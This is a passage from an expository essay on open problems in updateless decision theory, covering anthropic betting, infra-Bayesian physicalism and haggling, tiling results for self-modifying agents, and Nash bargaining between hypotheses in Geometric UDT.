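Philosophers dispute the assumption that the woman has an even chance of waking up as 1 or 2. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Some philosophers would give tails a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others would give it 2/3, because tails produces twice as many people.

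UDT bypasses the disagreement by asking which policy is best. If a ticket sells for c dollars and the agent cares about the total money that all the people have, the policy of buying is worth

0.5 × 2(1 − c) − 0.5c = 1 − 1.5c,

so each person should pay up to 67 cents. If the agent cares about the average per person, the policy is worth

0.5(1 − c) − 0.5c = 0.5 − c,

and the limit is 50 cents. These are the prices that people with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2 would pay. The agent never has to estimate the probability of tails given that she exists, but she does have to decide whether totals or averages matter.

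Dai first started thinking about updateless choice because of anthropic reasoning, and he knew of no good reason to believe that UDT's treatment of it is wrong. But he worried that UDT might only turn a problem about probability into a problem about ethics, where philosophers do not have a great record of finding solutions. The problem would be resolved if someone could show which preference about copies is correct, or that none is more correct than another.

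Kosoy and Appel propose a more ambitious theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, building on earlier work on infra-Bayesian learning. The agent's hypotheses cover both the physical world and the results of calculations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which calculations the physical world runs. The agent finds itself in the world by looking for its own calculation, and has no special status there.

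This theory gives definite answers in anthropic cases, but in 2023 Kosoy called them bizarre. They result from the monotonicity principle, a restriction on the agent's goals. Fitting human values to this principle might require accepting that experiences worse than death do not matter, and that only the best-off of several copies counts. Kosoy disliked that approach and hoped for a different version of the bridge transform.

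*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses new definitions to remove the requirement, which it calls the biggest limitation of the earlier theory. This is progress on an obstacle that Kosoy had linked to three of Dai's problems, namely self-referring values, anthropic reasoning and correlation without source code. But she had also warned that removing the requirement entirely might make anthropic reasoning a matter of preference again. The new definitions could therefore remove the strange answers but leave Dai's original question open.

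### Correlation without source code

A UDT agent can read its own source code and inputs, so whether its choice is correlated with another program's is a mathematical question, even if a hard one. A person who wonders whether her neighbour will choose as she does has no source code to read.

One reader thought that people manage without source code. Someone who urges a friend to vote because democracy would fail if nobody did is asking what would happen if everyone who reasons similarly reached the same conclusion. People make the same argument about throwing away plastic bottles. On this view, knowing something about where other people's habits of thought come from is enough for a rough estimate. Source code is just unusually good evidence, and even then one has to know that the printed text controls the agent.

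This shows that people use such reasoning, but not that they can tell how strong the correlation is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent who follows EDT should cooperate only if her partner matches her choice more than 62.5% of the time. If she knows that he grew up in the same town and read the same books, she has some reason to expect a match, but she can hardly tell from this whether the chance of one is 55% or 70%.

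Even among programs, it is unclear how similar two agents have to be to cooperate. A reader pointed out that agents might cooperate because they are alike or because they know each other's code. The reader expected the first kind of cooperation to break down after small changes to one program, but thought the second could survive large differences. Dai hoped that even large differences would not matter as long as both agents used something close to UDT. Otherwise, he said, the claim that UDT agents cooperate would be false or of little practical use, since they would rarely have identical code. The reader replied that one might hope so, but was not sure it was true.

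Kosoy suggested that people may have something like unconscious access to their own code, in the form of an intuition about which minds count as "me". Her theory might also be extended to agents who are uncertain about their own programs. Neither suggestion yet gives a person a number to use.

### Lowering one's demands

Kosoy disagreed with Dai that the problems were wide open. She traced all seven to two unfinished pieces of work, one on the monotonicity principle and one on a way of learning to play repeated games that she called infra-Bayesian haggling. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, an essay that a research trainee later wrote from her draft, sets out a procedure with four steps:

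1. The agent lists the hypotheses about the other players that fit everything it has observed.
2. Among these, it finds the ones that promise the highest payoff, and picks one at random according to its prior.
3. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until the other players do something the hypothesis rules out.
4. It returns to the first step.

The agent therefore starts with high demands and lowers them when they are not met. Kosoy noted a similarity to older "aspiration-based" learning algorithms. The falling demands also closely resemble the aspiration level of Simon's satisficers.

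In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players start by assuming that they can defect in every round while the other cooperates, for 5 points a round. Both defect and get 1 point, so both give up that hypothesis. They then try slightly lower demands, such as 4.5 points a round, which a player gets by defecting half the time against a constant cooperator. If both lower their demands at the same pace, the demands first become compatible at 4 points each, and the players cooperate from then on. If one player is slower, they might settle when that player still demands 4.5 and the other has come down to 2.

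A larger difference in pace can leave both of them with only 1 point. Suppose he has lowered his demand to 1 while she still demands more than 4.75. No pattern of play gives her that much and him at least 1. He can guarantee himself 1 point by always defecting, so he won't go any lower, and eventually she has to accept 1 as well.

The players also have to start cooperating in the same round. The haggling essay therefore gives them hypotheses with "passwords", such as "if I defect, cooperate and then defect again, the other player will cooperate from then on". Most attempts fail because the players finish their passwords at different times. With enough passwords of different lengths, they should eventually finish together, and each will then see what its hypothesis predicted.

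This last step is a conjecture. The essay does prove that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a very patient agent will in the long run average at least the payoff that hypothesis predicts. The proof assumes that the agent can always recover from a failed experiment, but it can't if its partner responds to a single defection by defecting forever.

In her first reply to Dai, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesian agents converge to Pareto-efficient outcomes, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. She soon withdrew the general claim. Two hagglers reach such an outcome if they lower their demands at a similar enough pace. With three or more players, even identical hagglers in a symmetrical game can end up with a result that everyone could improve on. Kosoy had also said that hagglers would always reach an efficient outcome in the game with two UDT agents and one CDT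 agent. In her corrected account, three identical hagglers all cooperate in that game, but if they are very different, one or all of them may defect.

Coalitions cause another difficulty. Suppose each of three players names one of the others. If two name each other, they get 10 points each and the third gets nothing. If no two do, everyone gets 7. Each haggler starts by demanding 10, so two of them eventually pair up. A player who doesn't know in advance who will be left out can expect 20 ÷ 3, about 6.7 points, so all three would have preferred to agree beforehand never to form a pair and get 7 each.

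Kosoy argued that the CDT agent in Dai's game could switch to haggling without losing anything, as long as it lowered its demands very slowly. The other two agents, who lower theirs faster and at the same pace, would settle on cooperation while it still defected. But if all three can choose their pace, each wants to be the slow one. Kosoy compared this choice to a game of Chicken in which slow haggling replaces going straight, so the conflict behind commitment races returns when agents choose how to learn.

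She did not see this as a defect that a better theory could fix. Any sensible driver swerves if a rock blocks the road. If an ideal theory gave one answer to every game, two drivers who followed it would do equally well in Chicken, with perhaps 3 points each, while the rock would get 4 against either driver. Dai answered that a rock is not a decision theory, so it does not raise the question of which theory to adopt. His answer is only partly convincing, because an agent that can rewrite itself could choose to behave like the rock.

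Dai found the rest of the proposal plausible but doubted it would work out. The mathematics was unfinished, and there was no agreed way to choose a haggler's prior. Kosoy thought the prior had to be subjective, since each prior suits some universes better than others, but Dai said he would find an arbitrary one unsatisfying. In his experience, new problems tend to appear just when a philosophical solution seems close. He admitted that the same scepticism had once led him to pay little attention when Bitcoin's inventor contacted him.

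Kosoy has since become more cautious. In a review of the haggling essay, she wrote that there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present" about when hagglers converge. She thinks the theory of a single agent is fairly close to the right general form, but she calls the interaction of several agents one of the most confusing challenges in the field. So by her account, a theory that handles puzzles about predictors still leaves much of the problem of other agents unsolved.

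### Agents that would not change themselves

Dai's game is about whether an agent would want to convert to another theory. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that would rather stay as they are. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. CDT does not tile because of Newcomb's problem.

Their first theorem covers the version of UDT that chooses a complete policy. It assumes a fair world, where an agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. In such a world, for every policy that involves rewriting oneself, another produces the same behaviour without rewriting and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself. Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because a single calculation fixes everything in advance and the agent never has to trust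 a later self whose choices it cannot predict. They also consider it unrealistic for a powerful agent to work out every response at once.

The older version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time, is more realistic but can get stuck on a worse choice. Suppose an agent twice chooses between a green button and a red one. It forgets the first choice before making the second, but always knows which try it is on. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance of pressing red on the other try is r, pressing red is worth $5r and pressing green is worth $10(1 − r). It therefore presses red whenever r is above two-thirds, and would then have a reason to rewrite itself.

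Demski and colleagues prove that this version tiles too, if no such traps arise and each rewrite changes only one response. The agent does not need to know what it will do later, only that it will follow the same rule. But it must value its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move. A bounded agent usually cannot do that, so the theorem still relies on something close to logical omniscience.

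*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, claims to remove this assumption. It first argues that if an agent misjudges its later choice by some amount, the benefit it sees in rewriting itself is at most that amount. It then argues that the average error shrinks to zero for the bounded agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which test advice by its results. If the proofs are correct, this is a real advance, but the result holds only on average over a long series of choices, and it still requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices fit together or an obligation to explore. Payor (2025) reports in *Working through a small tiling result* that a simple kind of tiling works if an agent proves that its successor will have proofs of safety, instead of proving safety directly.

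These results suggest that a UDT agent would keep using UDT in a fair world, but they do not give the CDT agent in Dai's game a reason to switch to UDT.

They do clarify the problem of being updateless about logic. Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging with a coin whose bias is unknown. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. If the real toss lands heads, the predictor asks for $10. If it lands tails, he pays $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after these particular practice tosses, the agent should estimate the coin's bias from them and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If he instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the evidence makes no difference, and the agent should always pay.

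UDT responds to evidence when the predictor takes that evidence into account. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, which could stop it from following poor early guesses about mathematics forever. They don't know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking. They think an earlier attempt by Demski and Soto did not produce a very good version of UDT. They conjecture that a few more conditions on the agent's beliefs would be enough.

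### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes a different proposal about bad priors. It supplies the concrete method missing from his essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), and it returns to the agent that is unsure whether only puppies or only rainbows matter. If, under each hypothesis, what happens in the other's world also matters, an ordinary UDT agent makes rainbows whatever it learns.

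Geometric UDT chooses a policy by Nash bargaining between the two hypotheses. By default, the agent follows the evidence, as an updating agent would. It departs from this only if it can find a policy that is better under both hypotheses, and among such policies it picks the one that maximises the product of the two gains. In the original example no such policy exists, so the agent makes puppies if puppies matter and rainbows if rainbows matter.

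The hypotheses can trade if the payoffs in the example change. Suppose the puppy world could produce either puppies worth 90 points or rainbows worth 200, and the rainbow world either puppies worth 180 or rainbows worth 100. If the agent follows the evidence, the puppy hypothesis gets 90 points and the rainbow hypothesis gets 100. If each world makes what the other hypothesis values, they get 180 and 200. The agent therefore makes rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world.

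A reader objected that the original UDT agent was right, because if both hypotheses assign equal importance to both worlds, the agent gains nothing by finding out which world it is in and should make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski agreed for a case where an even split between puppies and rainbows best describes what people want. But if the split describes their ignorance of what they really want, he thought that making only rainbows risks an avoidable disaster. The disagreement is about whether people have true values that differ from their best current estimate of them, which the formula does not settle.

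The formula also has technical weaknesses. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, nothing can benefit both, so the agent ignores improvements for all the other hypotheses. A very broad set of hypotheses will contain many such pairs. Another reader noticed that the product of two losses is positive, so the agent could choose a policy that was terrible for both hypotheses unless it excluded such policies. That is easy to fix, but for opposite hypotheses Demski had only a tentative suggestion, to look for a sufficiently large coalition of hypotheses. Even if this works, it settles only how one agent should treat its own hypotheses, and two agents that start with different sets can still clash.

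### Applying the two checks

Progress on logical counterfactuals is harder to find. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe one approach based on graphical models and another based on searching for proofs. Demski and colleagues let an agent consider statements such as "I press green" in its own internal language. This avoids a contradiction as long as the agent does not already know what it will do, so the hardest cases remain open.

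The table applies the solitude check (would the problem remain without other agents?) and the free-computation check (would it remain if calculation used no resources?) to Dai's seven problems. Some entries are debatable, especially where it is unclear whether a copy or a later self counts as another agent.

| Problem | Without other agents | With free computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-referring values** | Remains. Someone who always wants pleasure now disagrees with her later selves even if nobody copies her. | Remains. Calculation does not settle whose pleasure should count. |
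| **Commitment races and updatelessness about logic** | Disappears. A race needs a rival, and paying over a digit of pi needs a predictor. | Partly remains. Rivals can still gain by committing first, but an agent who always knew the digit has no earlier ignorance to return to. |
| **Anthropic reasoning as preference** | Remains. The absent-minded driver has a similar problem with nobody else on the road. | Remains. Calculation does not show whether totals or averages matter. |
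| **Two UDT-like agents and one CDT agent** | Disappears. The CDT agent gains only because others cooperate with him. | Remains. Which partner the lottery picks is a fact about the world and not the result of a calculation. |
| **Game theory for UDT agents** | Disappears. A game needs at least two players. | Remains. Programs with unlimited computation can still have many equilibria. |
| **Correlation without source code** | Disappears in its main form, which is about other people's choices. | Remains. People lack the text they would need to start the calculation. |
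| **Logical counterfactuals** | Remains. The five-and-ten problem has only one agent. | Partly remains. An agent with an oracle and the right design takes the $10, but a longer search for proofs does not help a badly designed one. |
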